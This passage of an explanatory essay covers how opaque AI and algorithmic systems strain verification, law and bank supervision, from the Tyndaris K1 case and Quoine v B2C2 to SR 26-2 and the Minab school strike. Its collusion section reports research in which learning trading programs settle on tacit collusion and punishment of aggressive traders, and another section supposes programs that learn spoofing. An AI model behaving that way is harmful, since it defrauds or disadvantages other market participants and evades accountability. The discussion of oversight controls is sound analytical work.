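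K1's forecast for 14 February looks better than the trade's result, because the stop-loss closed the position before the index rebounded. The stop-loss locked in the loss, and anyone can understand an instruction to sell at 1.4%. The issues that Simmons & Simmons list for trial were similarly ordinary, and included what Tyndaris had said about K1, how it had tested the system, whether it had enough expertise and how much people should have intervened. A judge could have decided most of these from emails, contracts and test records without learning why K1 forecast a rise in the index.

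The lawyers also considered the defence that an AI system's independent decision breaks the chain of causation between the manager and the loss, but they doubted that it would persuade a court. The parties settled in May 2020, so no judge had to decide the question, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025).

### How long it takes to verify a strategy

Two months of trading could not have shown whether K1 worked. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, S. This is its average yearly return above the interest on cash, μ, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns, σ. If returns in different years are independent, the average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. The t-statistic counts how many standard errors the average lies above zero:

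t = μ / (σ/√T) = S × √T

Researchers often use a t-statistic of 2 as a threshold because a worthless strategy reaches it by luck only about 2% of the time. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the expected t-statistic takes 16 years to reach 2 (0.5 × √16 = 2), and even then the strategy has about a 50% chance of falling short. If K1 had an exceptional Sharpe ratio of 2, its expected t-statistic after two months would have been about 0.8.

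A loss is weak evidence too. If yearly returns follow a bell curve, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 does worse than cash in 31% of years, and a worthless one does so in 50%. An investor who thought the strategy equally likely to be good or worthless should raise the chance that it is worthless from 50% to 62% after one year of doing worse than cash.

The problem is worse when a firm has searched for its strategy by computer. Suppose it tests 1,000 worthless strategies on past data and keeps the best. The winner will typically have a t-statistic of about 3.2 by luck alone. Over 16 years of data, that corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.8, which looks better than the genuine strategy with a ratio of 0.5. If the tests are independent, the firm must raise its threshold to about 3.9 to limit the chance of accepting any worthless strategy to 5%. The table shows how long genuine strategies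 take, on average, to reach each threshold.

| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach 2 (one strategy tested) | Time to reach 3.9 (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 15 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 5 | 2 months | 7 months |

A firm that makes many small, fast trades may achieve a Sharpe ratio of 5 and can verify its strategy within a year without knowing why it works. A pension fund that adjusts its holdings once a month cannot do this. An auditor of either should ask how many strategies it tried and discarded. The more it discarded, the less impressive the record of the one it kept, and the auditor can take this into account without understanding the strategy.

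An investor who knows why a strategy should work needs less evidence that it does. Suppose that 20% of strategies with a sound economic rationale are genuine, but only 1% of those that a computer finds without one are. Suppose also that a genuine strategy has a 50% chance of passing the test and a worthless one has a 2.3% chance. Then about 85% of the passing strategies with a rationale will be genuine, but only 18% of those without one. This holds only if somebody stated the rationale before seeing the results. People can invent a plausible reason for almost any pattern, so a reason invented afterwards adds very little evidence.

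All of this assumes that a strategy's returns stay stable, and they often don't. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) studied 97 published predictors of share returns and found that the returns from trading on them were 58% lower after publication. A strategy can also earn small, steady gains for years, which give it an excellent Sharpe ratio, and then lose them all at once. In February 2018, the month of K1's large loss, a sudden jump in volatility badly hurt traders who had bet on calm markets, Bloomberg reports.

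### The "virtue of complexity"

Statisticians traditionally warn against fitting a model with more adjustable numbers than observations. Such a model can match past data perfectly, including the variation due to chance, and then predict badly. Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou (2024) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that this warning is mistaken for market returns. They proved that, under certain conditions, very large models predict better than small ones if the fitting method penalises large coefficients. Kelly is head of machine learning at AQR, a large American fund manager that trades using quantitative models.

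To test the idea, they started with 15 familiar predictors of the US stock market, such as interest rates and dividend yields. They combined these using random weights and passed the results through wave-shaped functions to produce up to 12,000 new predictors. In the best-known version, they fitted the model each month to only the last 12 monthly returns, predicted the next month's return, and used the prediction to decide how much of the market to hold. The strategy's performance improved as they added predictors, and it reduced its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the data.

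*Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) follows this procedure with 600 predictors and 12 observations, or 50 predictors per observation. According to the paper, the benefits of complexity disappear in practice beyond this ratio, and the theoretical limit is 10. Because the predictors are random, researchers average the results of several hundred draws to cancel out the noise.

Nobody could read thousands of coefficients on random waves and say why the model expects a good month. The fitting method, however, permits a much shorter description. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise

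Σₜ (rₜ − Sₜ′β)² + z|β|²

Here rₜ is the return in month t, Sₜ is the list of predictors for that month, and z sets the penalty on large coefficients. However many predictors there are, the resulting forecast is always a weighted sum of the past returns used in fitting:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

A person can therefore study 12 weights instead of 12,000 coefficients. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), Stefan Nagel showed that months get more weight when the original predictors resembled today's. Those predictors change slowly, so the most similar months in a 12-month window are usually the most recent ones. The model therefore buys after recent gains, a strategy traders have long called momentum. It also trades less when the predictors are volatile.

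Nagel then applied the method to artificial data in which gains tended to reverse. A model that learned from the data would have bet on reversals, but this one kept following momentum and performed poorly. He concluded that the original strategy had done well because this kind of momentum happened to be profitable in the historical data. In another 2025 critique, Daniel Buncic traced the apparent advantage of complex models partly to unusual modelling choices, such as leaving out the constant term that regressions normally include.

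Kelly and Malamud defended their position in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025). *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) continues this line of research, using up to 20,000 random predictors to try to estimate a lower bound on how predictable returns are. The aim is reasonable, since a model with little data may miss patterns that exist. Nagel's analysis weakens the best-known example more than it weakens the theorem, which could hold for larger data sets and better predictors.

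The short description also gave investors something that decades of simulated profits had not. It identified the conditions in which the strategy would fail.

### What managers can tell their clients

Anthony Todd, co-founder of the London fund manager Aspect Capital, said in a 2019 Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal that a firm using machine learning might be unable to explain why it held a position. He worried about losing "any explicit hypothesis about market behavior". Aspect was then testing such strategies before using them to invest clients' money. AQR had long preferred strategies with an economic rationale, but its co-founder Cliff Asness told the Financial Times in 2025 that it now left more decisions to machine learning.

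After a loss, a manager who buys cheap shares can say that cheap shares became cheaper, and the client can check this and decide whether they still believe in the idea. A manager whose strategy nobody can explain can say only that the loss was within the expected range. That is useful only if, before trading began, the manager wrote down the range and the loss at which trading would stop, because otherwise the manager can widen the range to fit any loss.

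Marcus Storr, who chose hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, said his team could not judge the code and judged a fund's set-up and research capacity instead. He had reason to be cautious, because funds that used AI in their core strategy had earned less than half the return of the S&P 500 in the three years to 2018.

Simmons & Simmons say that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects a company's board to take responsibility for understanding how the company uses AI, and that directors are unlikely to satisfy the regulator by saying "the machine knows best". Banks face more detailed requirements for testing and approving their models, a practice known as model risk management.

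### Offences that depend on intent

Some strategies make money illegally, and many of the offences depend on what a person meant or knew. American law bans spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is filled. A spoofer places large orders to create a false impression of demand, trades at the resulting price, and then cancels the large orders. In 2015 a jury in Chicago convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing with a computer program. The programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for, which gave prosecutors strong evidence of his intent.

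Suppose instead that a firm trains a program only to maximise profit, and the program learns that placing and cancelling large orders moves prices in its favour. Its orders could look just like Coscia's, but nobody at the firm asked for or knew about them.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues that legal tests of intent can fail when an AI system is opaque. These tests look for a person's aim or the basis on which they acted, but an opaque system may leave both its maker and its user without the relevant state of mind. Bathaee opposes strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault. He proposes a sliding scale based on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it. The ordinary tests of intent can still apply where a person supervises a transparent system. Where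 an opaque system acts alone, a court would ask whether the people who deployed it were careless in testing, monitoring or limiting it.

This shifts the inquiry to facts that a firm can record, but carelessness is a lesser wrong than fraud, and many fraud rules do not cover it. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation avoids part of this problem because it also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, whatever the trader intended.

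### Whose knowledge counts

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to determine what the relevant person knew after two computers traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine ran a trading platform and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, the standing offers to buy and sell that other users trade against. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked the program that placed these orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and the platform gradually ran short of offers.

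On 19 April the platform's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the currency Ether might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available. The only substantial offers left came from another trading firm, B2C2, whose director Maxime Boonen had programmed a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 Ether, worth roughly 12 Bitcoin, for 3,092 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

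Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a unilateral mistake. This defence can succeed if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. In Singapore, a court may also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably. But no person on either side knew about the trades when they took place.

The majority held that when a contract comes from a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, the court should examine what the programmer knew between writing the program and the formation of the contract. A firm therefore can't avoid responsibility if it discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and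 whether he was trying to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown" the morning after the trades, but the contracts had already been formed. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, though it won its appeal on a separate claim for breach of trust.

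One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented, writing that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did, so Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades.

The majority's test works because someone can ask the programmer of a deterministic program why it contains a particular price, and Boonen could answer. If a system had learned the price from data, its programmer might honestly not know why, and a court looking for guilty knowledge would find none, however strange the trade. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* notes that it is still unclear whose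 mental state matters when such a system makes the contract. The difficulty comes more from learning than from randomness, since nobody may know why a large neural network gives a particular output even when the network is deterministic.

Mance's test would still work for an opaque system, because it does not depend on what the programmer was thinking. Its weakness is that a price can surprise every reasonable trader and still be right, as AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the professionals. A court using the test would need to distinguish a strange price from an impossible one. That was easy in Mance's case, because the price was 250 times the market rate and the seller itself reported a breakdown.

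Opacity can also harm an organisation that says it was defrauded. Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid 4,170 tax refund claims worth about £1.4 billion through a largely automated system, and later sued in England for fraud. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) explains that SKAT had to prove it had relied on false statements in the claims. English law accepts that a computer system can rely on a statement if people designed it to pay only on the basis that the statement was true. SKAT gave no evidence that its system was designed this way, and the court found that the system paid any claim that arrived in the correct form. SKAT lost, and an appeal is due in March 2027. A bank whose AI system approves a fraudulent payment could face the same difficulty if it can't show which statements the approval depended on.

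### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law has a similar gap. It mostly relies on evidence of communication or shared intent between rivals, but trading programs may learn to restrain competition without either. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests this in a simulated market. In each round, several speculators learn something about an asset's value and decide how much to trade, while other investors trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price. When speculators buy heavily on good news, the price rises towards the true value and leaves less profit for all of them. They would earn more together by trading cautiously, but each could gain by trading more while the others hold back.

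Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps an estimate, Q, of how much profit an action a will bring in a situation s, and updates it after every round:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future profit counts. The programs often act at random at first and later mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. They do not communicate or know whom they are trading against. In a wide range of conditions, they settled on cautious trading and earned more than competing speculators would.

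They did so in two ways. When prices carried enough information about how the others had traded, the programs learned to trade cautiously as long as the last price move was moderate. After a sharp move, which usually meant that somebody had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while as punishment, which cut everyone's profits. Economists had described similar strategies in the 1980s for colluding firms in industries with few competitors.

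When prices were too noisy for this, the programs became cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose that aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8, but an unlucky run has left a program with an estimate of 3 for aggressive trading. It stops trading aggressively, so it never discovers that 3 is too low. If a lucky run had left it with an estimate of 17, it would have kept trading aggressively and the estimate would have fallen back towards 10, so only the pessimistic errors last. Dou and colleagues say this kind of collusion arises through "artificial stupidity" and the first kind through "artificial intelligence".

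In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. He is right about the word's ordinary meaning, and his objection is especially persuasive for programs that are cautious only because they learned badly. But whatever the behavior is called, other investors in the simulation trade in a less competitive market. If the law requires an agreement, nobody would have to answer for that harm, for the reason Brown gives.

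The experiments used simple programs in an artificial market, so they do not establish that real funds collude in this way. Real trading firms use more varied methods, which may make coordination harder. The risk could grow if many firms build their trading agents on the same few language models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or running on the same model, may make the same errors.

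A firm that used such a program would have little reason to investigate it, because its accounts would show steady profits and a good Sharpe ratio, which is the evidence investors want from a strategy they cannot understand. A regulator could run several firms' programs against one another in a simulated market, where it knows what competitive profits would be, and check whether the programs earn more than that. It would not have to explain any program's reasoning, but it would need access to the programs and a simulation realistic enough for them to behave as they do in the real market.

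## Bank supervisors and models that cannot be explained

Government examiners regularly ask American banks how they know that their quantitative models work. From 2011, their questions drew on guidance about model risk management, which regulators rewrote in April 2026. Regulators had written the old version on the assumption that an independent expert could understand a model well enough to argue with the people who built it. The new version relies less on that assumption and leaves out the AI systems that are hardest to understand.

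### What regulators asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve wrote *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covers losses from errors in a model and from misuse of a sound model by people who misunderstand its limits.

The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has little incentive to find faults in a model if their bonus depends on launching it, and little influence if managers can ignore their findings.

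Validation has three core elements. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened. In ongoing monitoring, it checks that the model still suits its products, customers and markets. To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators assess the model's design, including whether its methods and variables are supported by evidence and consistent with published research and sound industry practice. The regulators also expected banks to review every model at least once a year and to document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works.

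Judging a model's design can expose errors before they affect any outcome. A mortgage model built during years of rising house prices may match all the past data and still fail badly when prices fall.

A fraud model shows how opacity makes this harder. Suppose that a bank handles 10 million card payments a month, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. It blocks suspicious payments using a points table and wants to replace the table with a neural network that has 300 inputs. In a test on last year's payments, the monthly averages were:

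| | Points table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Frauds stopped | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Frauds missed | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Honest payments blocked | 45,000 | 43,000 |

Validators can read the points table line by line. If it adds 20 points for a payment from a new phone, they can ask why, and whether this would harm honest customers who have just bought a phone. With the network, they can inspect the training data and the list of inputs, but they cannot see why a particular combination of inputs produces a high score, and the builders cannot tell them. Validators therefore cannot challenge the network's reasoning, however independent and influential they are.

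SR 11-7 did not forbid such a model. When a bank could not use a main validation tool, the Federal Reserve expected it to tell senior managers about the model's limitations and compensate for them, for example by restricting the model's use or relying on other models as well. The bank might run the network for three months without acting on its scores, then let it block payments of up to $1,000 while staff decided on larger ones. An examiner could accept this arrangement or object that nobody had shown the network to be conceptually sound.

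### Accepting less explanation in exchange for safeguards

In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed guidance on models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institute is part of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Few of the guidance documents mentioned explainability, but many of their requirements depended on it. For example, several regulators expected a bank's directors to understand its models well enough to challenge them.

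Applied strictly, such requirements could exclude deep neural networks and large language models, because nobody can conclusively trace one of their outputs to particular inputs. The UAE's central bank comes close to this by telling banks to treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. In a 2024 British survey, half of the firms reported only partly understanding the AI they used, so a rule like the UAE's would affect many systems already in service. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out the irony that a lack of explainability tends to raise the risk grade a bank gives a model, which in turn brings stricter demands for an explanation.

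Tools such as Shapley values do not solve the problem. Their explanations may misrepresent what the model did, and a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. An explanation that holds for some customers may fail for others, and misleading explanations can look plausible. The most serious defect for a supervisor may be that there is no accepted measure of whether a bank's explanation is correct or complete. Even an accurate explanation may be too long to help, since research cited in the paper suggests that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

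Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could waive part of the explainability standard for a complex model that clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. The shortfall in explanation would have to be limited, and the regulator would consider how risky the use was. In return, the bank might have to frequently test whether the model's results were stable, monitor its outputs, and strengthen its data controls and human oversight. It could also install circuit breakers, which stop a model automatically in extreme conditions, and would have to be ready to withdraw a high-impact model quickly if a flaw appeared.

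A circuit breaker would be easy to add to the fraud network, which blocks about 1,700 payments on a normal day. If the network blocked more than 5,000 in a day, the bank could automatically switch back to the points table. This would contain a fault that suddenly blocked thousands of honest customers, even if nobody knew the cause, but it would not detect an increase in missed fraud.

Safeguards like these work best when errors appear quickly. They are less effective for models that calculate how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses in a severe crisis, because such crises are rare and decades may pass before anyone can check the estimate. For these models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing opaque methods only for certain types of risk, or setting a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement.

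The current international rules, Basel III, set a floor on a bank's capital requirement at 72.5% of the result from a standard formula. Suppose the formula requires $8 billion of capital and a bank's opaque model puts the figure at $4 billion. The floor raises the requirement to $5.8 billion, and a stricter floor of 85% would raise it to $6.8 billion. A floor limits the damage from an error that nobody can detect, but it also reduces the bank's reward for building a better model.

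The waiver would do little for large language models. They are among the hardest models to explain, so their shortfall in explainability is unlikely to count as limited. According to the paper, banks may have to restrict them to low-risk work.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

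Conceptual soundness now has a looser meaning. Validators still assess a model's design, assumptions and data, but the agencies say theoretical review "may be important for some models" and that for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Validators of the fraud network could therefore measure which inputs most affect its scores, or compare its results with those of the points table.

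These two methods find different faults. Suppose that 3,000 of the 7,000 frauds the network stops each month are committed by one gang whose members all use the same outdated version of a phone app. The network has learned to treat that version as a sign of fraud. When the two models are benchmarked on last year's payments, the network looks better, stopping 7,000 frauds a month to the points table's 5,000. An interpretability measure would probably rank the app version among the network's most important inputs, and a validator could then ask what would happen if the gang updated the app. The network would then stop only 4,000 frauds a month, fewer than the points table.

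Interpretability measures might thus allow a better challenge than a review of the network's theory, despite the weaknesses that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list. But the Federal Reserve offers these measures and benchmarking as alternatives, so a bank could choose benchmarking alone and never learn about the app.

Monitoring would expose the problem fairly soon, whereas a trading strategy can take decades to verify. After the gang updated its phones, missed frauds would rise from about 100 a day to 200, and chance typically moves the daily figure by only about 10. If customers took two weeks to report a fraud and the average fraud was $200, the bank would lose an extra $280,000 (14 × 100 × $200) before the reports began to arrive.

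The agencies also no longer expect a review at least once a year, and now let the timing depend on the model. This change matters little for a fraud model, which a bank should check daily anyway, but more for a mortgage model, whose faults may stay hidden until a recession. Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need, perhaps a sudden wave of fraud, may justify using it before validation, with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

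SR 11-7 generally expected validators to have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises it, though the experts who challenge a model still need to be independent enough to stay objective. The agencies no longer specify that someone unfamiliar with the model should be able to understand it from its documentation.

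The most quoted clause is "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". It changes less than it appears to, because a rule the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticising a bank just for departing from guidance. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. If the bank never monitored its fraud network and losses grew, examiners could still intervene, but they would have to show that the practice was unsafe, not just that it departed from the guidance.

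The exclusion of newer AI is a bigger change. The Federal Reserve leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. It describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank must choose its own controls for them. Other machine-learning models, including the fraud network, remain in scope.

### What critics say was lost

An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), complains that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI themselves, especially those about agents. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) also notes that the guidance leaves a gap on generative and agentic AI, and that countries' approaches increasingly differ. A bank with offices in London and New York may have to justify the same model in two ways. IBM Promontory's *Decoding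 the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management* is less critical, concluding that the agencies largely kept the old principles but gave less detail on how to apply them.

Some of the lost detail was about explainability. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the new guidance, withdrew a 2021 booklet for examiners that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited as an example for other regulators. When a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the booklet called for a decision on whether the model was explainable enough for its use. SR 26-2 has no equivalent, so a bank can validate the fraud network without deciding how much explanation is needed to block a customer's payment.

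Comments from firms in Britain give some support to the agencies' choice. At AI roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several participants said that the traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings was not tenable for increasingly complex AI. The firms also suggested that they might be cautious about AI partly because they want to prove full compliance. They would benefit from lighter rules, but a requirement nobody can meet either keeps useful models out or encourages paperwork that only appears to meet it.

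That argument supports changing the test for opaque models, but not leaving the most opaque ones without a test. The agencies seem to recognise this. The OCC announced in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

### Grading risk by consequence

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were still questioning banks about AI governance, outside suppliers and kill switches during routine examinations. In September, a group representing state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that its members may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

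On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), that applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that American law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

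Suppose the bank adds an agent, built on a large language model, that reads each fraud alert, messages the customer and freezes the account if the reply looks suspicious. The OCC says a bank may classify the agent's risk by the potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

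By this standard the account-freezing agent would rank as high-risk, because wrongly freezing an account might make a customer miss a rent payment. The same language model would rank much lower if it only summarised alerts for staff, although it would be just as opaque. A one-line rule that froze every account with two alerts would also rank high, even though SR 26-2 does not count such simple rules as models.

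Grading systems by consequence focuses attention on those that can do the most harm and spares the bank from explaining harmless ones. But the bank must foresee what a system could do if it failed, which is straightforward for a model that can only block a payment and much harder for an agent with access to many accounts and tools. Explainability could still affect a system's grade. Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists it as a factor, along with whether a decision is reversible.

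Morrison Foerster also describes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank could let the agent freeze an account for an hour under supervision, but require an employee's approval for a longer freeze. The framework suggests monitoring rare harmful events as well as average performance. At 1,700 alerts a day, an agent that handled 99.9% of them correctly would still mishandle about 50 a month.

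The framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves by it. Banks must still follow existing laws, including the requirement to tell borrowers why they were refused. An examiner therefore has a detailed list of questions to ask about the account-freezing agent, but little to judge the answers against beyond those laws and the general ban on unsafe practices.

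The two American documents and the one they replaced would lead to different treatment of the bank's systems:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (April 2026) | OCC framework (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System** | Fraud network | Fraud network | Account-freezing agent |
| **Validate** | Review the design and its theory, and test results against real frauds | Test results against real frauds, and use interpretability measures or benchmarking where theory is impractical | Test in proportion to the harm a wrong freeze could do |
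| **Limit** | Restrict use to make up for what validators cannot check | Set limits that suit the model's risk, especially if use begins before validation | Define which actions are allowed and which need a person's approval |
| **Monitor** | Continuously, with a full review at least once a year | As often as the model and its data require | Track averages and rare harmful events, with a tested way to suspend the agent |

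### Naming a manager who answers for the system

In 2023, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also published guidance on models. Its principles apply to any technology, as Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) explains. Britain also decides in advance who will answer if something goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, a bank's most senior managers need regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for.

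If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position, even if the manager did not make the decision or build the AI system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers how this test would apply to AI.

A case that did not involve AI suggests how the test might work. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The PRA did not need to show that Abarca should have understood the technical faults himself. Similarly, a manager responsible for an opaque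 fraud model could be held accountable for accepting a supplier's accuracy figures without checking them, even if nobody could explain why the model blocked a particular payment.

American guidance is less definite about individual responsibility. The Federal Reserve calls it sound practice to specify who is responsible for each stage of a model's life, and the OCC's framework suggests naming accountable executives. Both let the bank decide how to assign responsibility.

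Some officials now think responsibility for a whole process matters more than having a person check each output. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports this view from executives at the Bank of England and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a person in the loop for everything an AI agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

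The fraud example supports them. The bank handles about 333,000 payments a day. If a person took five minutes to check each one, the bank would need nearly 3,500 people working eight-hour days, and shoppers cannot wait five minutes at a till. About 18 people could check the 1,700 payments that the network blocks, but they would never see the frauds it lets through. A manager accountable for the whole process would have a reason to sample the payments it allows too.

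The Financial Stability Board (FSB) consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to a system's risk, autonomy and explainability. If a more explainable system is not feasible, the FSB suggests that a bank should consider other controls to compensate. The law firm Freshfields notes that the FSB describes six forms of oversight, from a person approving every decision to much lighter arrangements. The FSB does not intend these suggestions as an international standard.

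A manager can be named as responsible for a model without being told what that responsibility requires. A Bank of England witness told a UK Parliament committee that only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used. Addleshaw Goddard reports a call for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, to explain how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about AI. Without that explanation, a manager cannot be sure whether benchmarking an opaque model is enough, or whether a regulator will later decide that a reasonable person would also have asked about the app version. Detailed guidance on validation could make this clear before anything went wrong.

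## The Minab school strike and review of AI-assisted targeting

An army cannot undo a mistaken strike the way a bank can release wrongly frozen money the next day, so any check on a target has to work before the attack. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that uses AI, to help plan its attacks.

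The decision to strike the school was wrong, and the military could have found the mistake by checking. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, especially for a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026.

### What happened in Minab

At about 11 a.m., after hearing that war had begun, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school started calling parents to collect their children. About twenty minutes later, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school in quick succession. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian deaths in war, puts the death toll at 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children. Iranian authorities first announced 168 deaths, then in April revised the figure to 156, including an unborn child.

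President Donald Trump said that Iran itself had probably hit the school. However, weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, and the US is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible.

The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images described in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) show that a wall separated the school from the base by October 2016. By 2018 the school's brightly painted walls were visible from space, and it later had a website with dozens of photographs of pupils. The base was still less than 100 yards away, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's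 AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

The missiles seem to have hit what the planners aimed at. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact.

The planners were wrong about the building, and the decision to strike was unsound even on the information available at the time. An American analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, and anyone could have found the school on the internet.

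### What Maven does

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two kinds of software produced by Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system. Computer vision models, trained on large amounts of drone video and other imagery, detect objects such as vehicles. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines information from drones, satellites, radar and text on one screen. More than 100,000 military personnel now use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

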